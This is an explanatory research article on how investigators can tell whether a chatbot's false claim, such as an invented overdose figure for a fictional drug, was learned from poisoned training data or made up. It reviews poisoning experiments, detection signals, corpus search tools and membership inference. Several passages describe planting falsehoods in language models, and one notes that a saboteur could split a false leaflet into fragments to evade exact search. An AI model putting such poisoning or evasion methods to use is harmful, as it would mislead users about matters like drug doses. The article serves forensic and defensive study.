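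Scores since then have depended heavily on the test. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUC of only 0.595, while a detector combining 31 measures, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) matched earlier performance with 41% fewer samples on average. The version in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) is more practical for checking a dose in a long answer. It draws 25 answers, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or leave open one chosen claim, and calculates the entropy across those three groups.

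These AUCs measure how well a method separates wrong answers from right ones, but the investigator already has a wrong answer and wants to find its cause. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy isn't suited to consistent, learned errors, which their definition of confabulation excludes. High entropy is therefore evidence of confabulation, but low entropy is compatible with either a learned falsehood or one made up on the spot.

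Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They drew 15 random answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. On four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, semantic entropy had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The low AUCs are partly a result of how the errors were chosen, because an answer that never varies has an entropy of zero whether it is true or false.

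Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors, and repeated questions can't explain them. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or later supervised training may cause these errors, but leave the cause open.

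Asking other developers' models the same question gives some further evidence. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If several unrelated models all give 200 mg, it becomes more likely that the figure came from a false claim on the public web, though the models may all tend to guess round numbers. If only one model gives it, the source could be that developer's own data or a guess that only that model makes.

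### Signals inside the model

An investigator with the weights can also examine hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each processing layer to predict its next token. Several research groups have searched these for signs that a model is recalling something instead of guessing.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into separate patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Some patterns indicated whether the model could recall facts about an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing these patterns altered whether the chat version of the model refused to answer, which shows that they influence the output.

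Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patterns associated with being unable to answer are active by default, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model answers. The researchers could make the model answer when it lacked the information, or decline when it had it, by altering these patterns. They also traced to this mechanism one real confabulation, in which the model recognised a researcher's name and attributed a paper to that researcher without being able to recall one.

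That example shows why familiarity with the drug's name can't settle where the false dolvarine dose came from. If the model doesn't recognize the name but gives a precise dose anyway, confabulation is the better explanation. But if it does recognize the name, it may have learned the false dose from planted leaflets, or it may have learned plenty about dolvarine except the dose. Anthropic also worked from selected examples in which its methods had given a clear picture, so the mechanism may not account for most confabulations.

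In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of such signals. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model from using the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Answering "Chicago" for Obama would be an associated error, since many texts link him with the city, while naming a random city for an unknown person would be unassociated.

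On the Llama model, standard detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. The associated errors passed through much the same internal steps as correct recall. Training the model to refuse worked for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. Unassociated errors made up 94% of answers about the least-known subjects and 34% of answers about the best-known, while associated errors made up 1% and 14%.

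An associated error, one that draws on what the model learned about the subject, isn't necessarily a learned falsehood. Even if every training document linking Obama with Chicago is true, the model can combine them into the false claim that he was born there. Similarly, a model might give 200 mg as the dose of dolvarine because accurate leaflets mention a 200 mg pack. Hidden states may show that the answer draws on something about the drug, but not whether a training document stated that dose.

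Other researchers have separated errors that a model makes because it lacks the right answer from errors it makes despite having it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) found errors of the second kind across several models and datasets, with different models failing on different questions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can make these errors with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) starts with questions that the model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then looks for equivalent wordings that produce an error.

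An investigator can do the same with dolvarine. If the model reliably answers a plain question with 20 mg but answers a chattier one with 200 mg, simple ignorance can't be the explanation. Poisoning is still possible, because the model could have learned both figures from a corpus containing correct and planted leaflets, and different wordings might bring out each.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states to detect one property. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built probes to detect whether an answer comes from the supplied text or the model's weights. To make their training set, AttriWiki, they checked which names in Wikipedia passages a model could recall. They removed those names, so that the model had to use its weights, and left in the names it couldn't recall, so that it had to read them in the text.

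On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over both classes. Classifiers that had only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed part of the answer, but not most of it. A simpler probe was still 0.92 to 0.99 accurate on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy was lower when the supplied text contradicted the model's knowledge (0.77 to 0.81) and when the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage (0.72).

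Brink and colleagues' probe is a useful cross-check on replay, especially when switching off search changes the chatbot's task. But every model needs its own probe, and the probe can't distinguish between a dose learned from poisoned data and one the model guessed, because both come from the model's weights.

### What planted falsehoods look like

Researchers can plant a false fact themselves and then study how the model behaves. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on statements about 52 facts. They wrote the statements in the style of news reports, encyclopedias, forums and social media. Some gave the correct answer and some a plausible wrong one, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. To measure the model's preference, they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

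preference = log p(correct answer, given the question) − log p(false answer, given the question)

If a model gave 20 mg a probability of 0.02 and 200 mg a probability of 0.60, its preference would be ln 0.02 − ln 0.60 = −3.4. A negative number means the model gives the falsehood a higher probability than the truth.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. That rose to between 27% and 33% when half the statements were false, and to above 55% when at least 90% were. The share of answers that matched neither the right answer nor the planted one mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. The models were replacing right answers with planted ones instead of becoming more erratic, which is why semantic entropy can be low for a learned falsehood.

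A model's preference often stayed steady over many checkpoints and then flipped suddenly, in one condition after about 1,000 training steps. An investigator with saved checkpoints could look for such a jump and search the data that the model processed just before it. Early in training, the models also gave fluent reasons for the false answers, for instance that helium has four protons, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a claim is true or well sourced.

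Churina and colleagues used an extreme setup in which the extra training text consisted entirely of statements about the chosen facts. A 10% share of false statements in that text is therefore not comparable to 10% of a web crawl. The experiment shows what a learned falsehood can look like, but not how many false leaflets it would take to produce one in a commercial model.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu asked whether a model that repeats a planted falsehood also acts on it. They trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion weights on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. Each model had a matched control, trained on the same number of statements in the same positions but with the true capital. The controls help separate the effects of the falsehoods from changes that any further training causes.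 In one model, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell 4.39 points after the false training, but was only 0.31 points lower than in its truthful control.

When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. To test whether the falsehood also affected decisions, Tian and Rizoiu used a game with eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contains a country's capital, and a fixed rule selects the card that best fits its answers. The model sees neither the full set of cards nor any sign that its answers will determine a choice. Training on the false capital made the rule select that city more often in every model, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the control. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

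| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False capital wins, truthful control | False capital wins, false training | True capital wins, truthful control | True capital wins, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

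The game's rule can correct one wrong answer, which hides some of the effect. But on single questions that separated the false capital from the true one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false capital only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthful controls. Most of the gap between direct answers and decisions therefore existed before the rule was applied.

Planted falsehoods also affected decisions when the direct answer was still correct. In a test with half as many false statements, two small Qwen models each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 in the larger model. In the smaller model, the average margin in favour of the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. An investigator who records only whether the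 answer is right would miss this change, so it is worth comparing the model's probabilities with those of an earlier or clean version.

A developer's correction can also make a planted falsehood harder to detect. After Tian and Rizoiu retrained one set of poisoned models on the true capitals, the models preferred the right answer 96.4% to 100% of the time but chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Clean models given the same correction chose the right card in 88.4% of games. Poisoned models whose original training data had included the true statements alongside the false ones still scored 82.7% in the game after correction.

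Their other experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained three copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. They then gave each copy 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

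The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the copies trained on the false posts, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to requests that did not mention arson. The rate varied a lot between the copies trained on the false posts (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers), but no control copy exceeded 1 of 12.

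Only seven of the 15 answers gave 183 arrests, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. An investigator who calculated semantic entropy on the number would see disagreement and might diagnose a confabulation, although the models had learned the story of the arrests from the posts. Copies trained on neutral text also often gave 133 when asked how many people police had charged, so 133 was probably a guess. One sentence can therefore combine a learned claim with a made-up detail, so each part needs its own test.

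Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led to the false story. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 7 of 12 answers even with the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 with 183. Passages that described charges instead never led to such claims with either number.

### Stable guesses and hidden falsehoods

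Repeated answers can make a stable confabulation look like a learned falsehood. They can also miss a learned falsehood that appears only under some wordings. Further questions can guard against both errors.

The best check for a stable confabulation is to ask the same question about other drugs. If the chatbot gives 200 mg for invented drug names and for real drugs as obscure as dolvarine, the figure is probably its usual guess for an unfamiliar medicine. If it gives 200 mg for dolvarine but a range of doses for the others, it associates the figure with dolvarine in particular. That association could still have an innocent source, such as the 200 mg pack, which the model has turned into a false limit.

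A hidden falsehood may appear only in response to certain kinds of question, so an investigator should try direct questions, paraphrases, practical tasks and other languages. In the bushfire experiment, the arrest claim appeared in 7 of 9 answers to requests for a public briefing, but in 8 of 27 answers to all other requests. When Churina and colleagues trained models on false statements in English, questions in English increasingly got the planted answer, but the same questions in Russian more often got answers that matched neither the true nor the false version. The investigator should analyse each kind of question separately, because pooling the results could make a falsehood that appears reliably under one wording look like random variation.

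The following results for dolvarine are invented, with fifty answers per row.

| Request | Answers giving 200 mg |
|---|---|
| "What is the maximum daily dose of dolvarine?" | 4 |
| "Write a ward handover note for a patient on dolvarine, with the dose limit" | 41 |
| The same note for five equally obscure drugs, ten answers each | 3 |

Judging by the direct question alone, the false dose would look like an occasional guess. The handover notes show that the chatbot gives it regularly in the setting where it could do the most harm, and the last row shows that it does not write 200 mg in every such note. If that row had also been about 40, the chatbot would more likely have a general tendency to write 200 mg than have learned the figure for dolvarine. The investigator therefore has good reason to search the training data for text that connects the drug with the dose, including documents written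 in the style of ward notes.

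## Search the training data for the claim

The most direct way to find out whether a chatbot learned the 200 mg dose from its training data is to search that data for it. Usually only the developer has the data, but a few organisations publish everything they train on. One is the Allen Institute for AI, whose OLMo 2 32B model was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of that text for every question would be far too slow, so investigators use an index, which a program builds once and can then search many times.

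### Searching for exact words

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes text with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. In "take 20 mg or take 200 mg", the order of the seven word positions is 2, 6, 7, 3, 4, 1, 5. Positions 1 and 5 are next to each other because both start with "take", and so are 7 and 3, which start with "mg". All occurrences of a phrase are therefore together in the list, and the program only has to find where they start and end. To find each end, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain that end, and repeats, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

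The researchers indexed 5 trillion tokens from four public collections. Indexing one collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took two days on a single machine and 10 terabytes of disk space. Counting a phrase in it then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The software also accepts combined queries, so an investigator can search for documents that contain "dolvarine" and either "200 mg" or "200mg". A combined query is a better first search than the chatbot's full sentence, which may not appear anywhere in the data.

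A suffix array is several times the size of the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index that is 44% the size of the text, though a long query can take 25 seconds. They indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days.

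These tools need someone to choose the search phrase, but *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's whole response and searches the full training data of the OLMo models, including the fine-tuning data. It finds every stretch of the response that appears word for word in the data and isn't part of a longer match. It then keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the conversation. Tracing an average response takes 4.5 seconds. GPT-4o rated the top document relevant in 63% of 98 test conversations.

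OLMoTrace could easily miss the source of a false dose. It measures a phrase's distinctiveness by multiplying its tokens' frequencies, so a short, ordinary phrase such as "200 mg" scores poorly and may be dropped. The investigator should also search the index directly for the drug's name and the figure.

Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this by using OLMoTrace to find the source of code snippets whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each new name had broken a long match into short pieces that also appeared in many other files. Replacing "maximum daily dose"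 with "never take more than" would break up a match for a sentence about dolvarine in the same way.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search method that tolerates some of these changes. The method represents words as lists of numbers, so it can match words with similar meanings, and it allows for added or missing words. It searches trillion-token collections in less than 0.3 seconds and has found test questions in training data that earlier tools missed. It still follows the wording of the query, so it could miss a completely rewritten sentence.

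### Searching by keyword and by meaning

Keyword ranking ignores word order. The standard method, BM25, gives each document a score for the query words it contains:

score = sum over query words of rarity × f(k + 1) ÷ (f + k(1 − b + bL))

rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

Here f is how many times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The corpus has N documents, of which n contain the word. The constants k and b are often set near 1.2 and 0.75. If 50 documents in a million contain "dolvarine" and 100,000 contain "dose", their rarities are 9.9 and 2.3, so a match on "dolvarine" counts about four times as much as a match on "dose". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, so in a document of average length, ten mentions score only 1.96 times as much as one.

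BM25 would find "Never take more than 200 mg of dolvarine" by matching the name and the figure. It would also rank highly both a page about 200 mg packs and a page warning that the 200 mg limit is false.

Search by meaning uses a language model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The program also turns the query into an embedding and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. This can find paraphrases and, with a multilingual model, translations. But a correct leaflet and a false one may differ by a single zero, so their embeddings will be almost identical. Computing embeddings for the entire corpus also takes far more computation than sorting words.

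The table shows what an investigator could expect from each method in the dolvarine case. These are expectations, not measurements.

| Form of the false dose in the corpus | Exact phrase | BM25 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own sentence | Finds it | Ranks it high | Ranks it high |
| A paraphrase | Finds fragments | Finds it if the name and figure remain | Ranks it high, beside correct leaflets |
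| A French leaflet | Misses it | May match the name and figure | Finds it with a multilingual model |
| One page says dolvarine has the same limit as a second drug, and another gives that drug's limit as 200 mg | Misses the link | May find only the first page | May find only the first page |
| A model's rewrite of a false leaflet | Finds any wording that survived | Finds it if the name and figure remain | Ranks it high, beside correct leaflets |

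When a claim is spread over several documents, the investigator has to guess the intermediate steps and search for each one. For a claim about a drug, this means listing its brand names, its chemical relatives and the products it often appears with.

Developers increasingly train on text that language models have written, sometimes by rephrasing web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that this can make the source of an error harder to identify. A search of the final training data might find the rewritten leaflet but not its source, while a search of the original crawl might find the leaflet without showing that the model ever trained on a version of it. The investigator needs both collections, and ideally a record of which page each rewrite came from.

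### Telling a source from a look-alike

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well search methods distinguish a true source from other documents on the same topic. They used language models to write FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and concepts. They paraphrased each article and wrote new documents around its main facts. They also made "anti-documents", which keep the article's topic, name and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer questions about it.

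The researchers continued pretraining nine open models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on FakeWiki and then asked them questions about the articles. Each search method ranked documents by how likely they were to support a model's answer. Recall@10 is the percentage of answers for which a genuine version of the source appeared among the top ten documents.

Their best method, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that scores how well an answer and a document fit together. For each training example, it minimises

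loss = −log [e^s(source) ÷ (e^s(source) + sum of e^s(wrong document))]

where s is a document's score for that answer. If the source scores 2 and two wrong documents score 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. If an anti-document scores 3 instead of 1, the loss rises to 1.35, so training pushes the network to score look-alikes lower. The network trained on answers about 80% of the articles, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

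| How the researchers asked the question | Best existing method | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones, plus a key | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirectly or in several steps | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The middle column uses the best of eleven methods for each model and type of question. Li and colleagues give that average as 35.0 in an abstract on Microsoft's website, based on a comparison with seven methods.

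Even ScoringModel failed to rank the source in the top ten for 48% of answers on average, and for 82% when the question was indirect. The chatbot gave the false dolvarine dose mainly in ward handover notes and rarely when asked directly, so the investigator should restate the claim as a plain question and answer before searching. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and plain questions, searching with both the question and the answer, rather than the answer alone, raised the rate at which one embedding method found the source from 3.7% to 28.9%.

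Searching a real corpus would probably be harder, since FakeWiki contains thousands of articles and a commercial model trains on billions of documents. ScoringModel also needs answers whose sources are already known, which an investigator seldom has. The eleven existing methods did not include BM25, so the experiment doesn't show how well keyword ranking would have worked. A ranking method will return a top ten even when the model made up the answer, so somebody has to read those documents to check whether any of them contains the claim.

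### Interpreting matches and empty searches

If a matching document was in the data that the developer actually used, it shows that the claim was available to the model, but not that the document caused the answer. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating its matches as causes of a response, or even as support for it. Li and colleagues write that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim".

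Some matches contain a name from the claim but not the claim itself. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined software packages that language models had invented while writing code. Of 73 names invented by an early OLMo model, 28 appeared in its training data. For Llama 3 70B, 21 of 29 invented names appeared in C4, a public collection of web text used as a stand-in because Meta had not disclosed the model's training data. The researchers then read the matching documents for five invented packages from each model they studied. Some names belonged to a function inside another package, a file in somebody's private project or a program in a different language. The documents contained the name, but often no statement that a package with that name could be installed.

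An investigator should also count the documents that contradict the claim, although establishing the cause requires a removal test. If forty leaflets give 200 mg and three give 20 mg, the chatbot could plausibly have learned the false dose from them. A single 200 mg leaflet among three hundred correct ones would be a much weaker explanation, unless it came late in training or in the fine-tuning data. Searching for 50 mg and 100 mg is a useful comparison, because if those doses appear in just as many documents, the counts don't explain why the chatbot says 200 mg.

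An empty search is evidence of confabulation, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a source if one existed. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of the result under one explanation by its probability under another. Suppose a search of the whole corpus finds the source of a learned falsehood 80% of the time and never returns a false match. An empty result is certain if the model confabulated and has a 20% chance if it learned the claim, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 in favour of confabulation. If the search covers only a quarter of the corpus and the source is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the search finds the source 20% of the time. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which is very weak evidence.

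The investigator can estimate how often the search finds a source by running it on true but obscure facts that the model reproduces reliably. The test should also cover fine-tuning data, because a few hundred sample conversations are easy to forget next to a trillion-token crawl.

Exact search can also fail because a model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by retraining models from scratch. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half, then deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model could still finish about 40% of the passages. The data still contained near-copies and shorter overlapping pieces,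 and some passages followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

The researchers also built fine-tuning sets that taught a model to reproduce a chosen text without containing any long stretch of it. In one approach, they split the text into overlapping fragments. A saboteur could hide a false leaflet the same way, and a search for its full sentences would find nothing. The investigator should therefore also search for short fragments and look for unusual clusters of documents that share them.

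### Investigating "vegetative electron microscopy" without the corpus

Snoswell and colleagues could not search GPT-3's training data, so they reconstructed the history of "vegetative electron microscopy" from published papers and the output of several models. Some steps of their explanation have much stronger support than others.

The evidence is strongest for the scanning fault, because anyone can check the columns on the old pages. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, had already suggested that the phrase came from a faulty scan of a 1959 article. Retraction Watch noted that a Google search for the phrase brought up that article, which suggests that a digital copy with the columns joined was in circulation.

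The Farsi mistranslation is plausible but unproven. Readers raised it in comments on the Retraction Watch story, and the one-dot difference between the two words is easy to verify. It would explain why so many of the papers had Iranian authors. But nobody has produced a Farsi draft or a translation record, and those authors could have copied the phrase from a badly scanned article. GPT-3 cannot have written the first two papers, because they came out before it existed.

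The completions are strong evidence that later models had learned the phrase. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a passage from one of the old articles, its 17 most probable completions all contained the phrase, which is unlikely to happen by chance with a meaningless term. However, the passages came from articles about bacteria that discussed both vegetative cells and electron microscopy, so the prompt itself may have made the combination more likely. A useful control would be to join the columns of similar articles that were scanned correctly and see whether the model completes those lines with equally odd phrases. If it does, the original completions are weaker evidence.

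The completions also can't show which document the model learned the phrase from. Prompts from the 1950s articles match the faulty scan best, but a model trained on the phrase only in the Iranian papers might still produce it after "vegetative".

The researchers linked the phrase to Common Crawl by comparing models. GPT-3 produced the phrase but GPT-2 and BERT did not, so they looked for a data source that only GPT-3 had used. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, according to *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021), and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists Common Crawl among the model's training sources, and Freethink reports that the researchers could make the link only because OpenAI had disclosed this.

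This is a correlation across three models that differed in other ways too. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. In their infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues found signs that larger models copy more of their training text word for word, so GPT-2 might have seen the phrase without learning it. GPT-3 also trained on additional books and more pages linked from Reddit, either of which could have contained the error. BERT is a poor comparison because it learned to fill in missing words instead of continuing a passage. Common Crawl is still the most likely source, since it supplied most of GPT-3's data, but the comparison doesn't rule out the other sources.

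GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 add little evidence that models learned the phrase from Common Crawl. Their developers have not published full lists of training data, and by the time those models appeared, the phrase had spread to more papers and to online discussions of research fraud. Both models could have learned it from those later texts.

A search of the old crawls would be a better test. Infini-gram already has an index of C4, which comes from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, before GPT-3's release. This avoids searching the full archive, which Snoswell and colleagues describe as too large for most researchers and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) puts at more than 9.5 petabytes. Finding the phrase in C4 would show that it was in the archive early enough. The three snapshots that Xu and colleagues indexed date from 2025, which is too late to show this. Even a match from 2019 wouldn't prove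 that GPT-3 was trained on the page, because OpenAI filtered Common Crawl before training, and only OpenAI can check whether the page was kept.

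## Test whether a document was in the training data when the data are closed

Suppose an investigator finds an old leaflet on the open web that gives 200 mg as the maximum dose of dolvarine, but the developer won't let anyone search the training corpus. The investigator can use membership inference to try to work out from the model's behaviour whether the leaflet was in that corpus. Researchers call documents in the training data members and all others non-members. They call the tests attacks because the tests could also be used to expose private records.

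### From low loss to the likelihood-ratio attack

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it processes, so the simplest test computes the loss on the leaflet and classifies it as training data if the loss is below a cutoff. Computing the loss requires the probability that the model gives each token of the leaflet. Anyone with the weights can calculate these probabilities, but a chat window doesn't show them.

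Loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A leaflet full of standard warnings will have a low loss in any model that trained on other leaflets, while a page of odd prose may have a high loss even if the model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) measured how well loss identifies training data in an image classifier. When half the images came from the training data, the loss test was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% were from the training data. None of the 1% with the highest loss were, so the test was much better at showing that an image was absent.

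Some refinements that take little compute try to correct for how predictable the text is. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, since any model assigns high probability to standard phrases. Another method compares the model's loss on the text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack measures predictability directly. The investigator trains many reference models similar to the target, half of them with the leaflet and half without, and computes the leaflet's loss in each. The attack fits a bell curve to each group and calculates

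score = p(target's loss, if trained with the leaflet) ÷ p(target's loss, if trained without it)

where p is the height of the curve for that group. Suppose the leaflet's loss averages 2.30 in the models that trained with it and 2.36 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both groups. The chatbot's model has a loss of 2.25, which is 0.625 standard deviations below the first average and 1.375 below the second:

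score = e^(−0.625²/2) ÷ e^(−1.375²/2) = 0.823 ÷ 0.389 = 2.1

The observed loss is about twice as probable if the model trained on the leaflet as if it did not, which is weak evidence that it did. To use less compute, the investigator can train only reference models without the leaflet and estimate how often their loss on it would be as low as 2.25, which here is about 8% of the time. The investigator can train these models before knowing which document will come under suspicion.

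Carlini and colleagues argue that such tests should be judged by how many members they find at a very low false positive rate, because a test can do well on average across all cutoffs without confidently identifying any member. Their attack, LiRA, found 1.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on a small GPT-2 model trained on the same text 20 times. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that evaluations often overstated the attack's success by using models that were overconfident on their training examples.

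### Results on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the likelihood-ratio attack on a far larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text from C4. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a fixed pool of up to 100 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about half the models, and members and non-members came from the same source. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number barely helped.

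In the settings closest to ordinary pretraining, each model processed every document once and trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend as the models grew. It was highest for a model with 85 million weights and was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion. Repeating the data strengthened the attack on a model with 140 million weights, raising the AUC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

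Even among the 1,000 documents that the attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it, compared with about 500 for random picks. The verdict on many documents could also change if the model were trained on the same data in a different order.

The attack is also impractical for an outsider, who can't afford to train dozens of models comparable to a commercial chatbot's and doesn't know what other data to train them on. The developer has the data and more computing power, but doesn't need the attack because it can search the corpus.

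In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that require less computation and no reference models, including the loss test and Min-K%. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data, the order in which the models processed it, and many checkpoints. That order was random, so text from before a checkpoint should resemble text from after it. They chose a checkpoint near the end of the first pass through the data and treated the earlier text as members and the later text as non-members.

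No method did significantly better than chance on any Pythia model from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013. At a false positive rate of 1%, the methods found between 0.6% and 2.5% of the members. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to run the likelihood-ratio attack, and note that the tests may still work on some kinds of text, such as computer code. Together with Hayes and colleagues' results, the benchmark suggests that one document usually leaves at most a faint trace, and that the low-compute methods can't separate that trace from the predictability of the text.

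### Why earlier tests seemed to work

Researchers had reported much better results before. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) gives an AUC of 0.86 for detecting books in a model's training data and 0.68 for academic papers. The study's non-members became available only after the model's release, so they could differ from the members in ways unrelated to training.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight datasets of this kind with blind classifiers, which sort documents into members and non-members without consulting the model. The blind classifiers beat the best published attack on every dataset. In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack found 43.2% of members, checking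 whether a passage mentioned any date from 2023 onwards found 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words found 94.7%. On a reconstruction of the 2023 study's book dataset, the blind method found 55.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the original attack.

Choosing documents closer together in time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One dataset was used to compare papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to one conference, because GPT-4 came out and the conference deadline passed that month. At a false positive rate of 1%, the published attack found only 2.5% of members, while checking for a few telltale words found 2.7%.

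The same thing happens with sound recordings. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.938 with a membership test on one popular speech dataset, but a blind classifier using only acoustic features scored 0.998. On two datasets where blind classifiers found almost no difference between members and non-members, the membership tests scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

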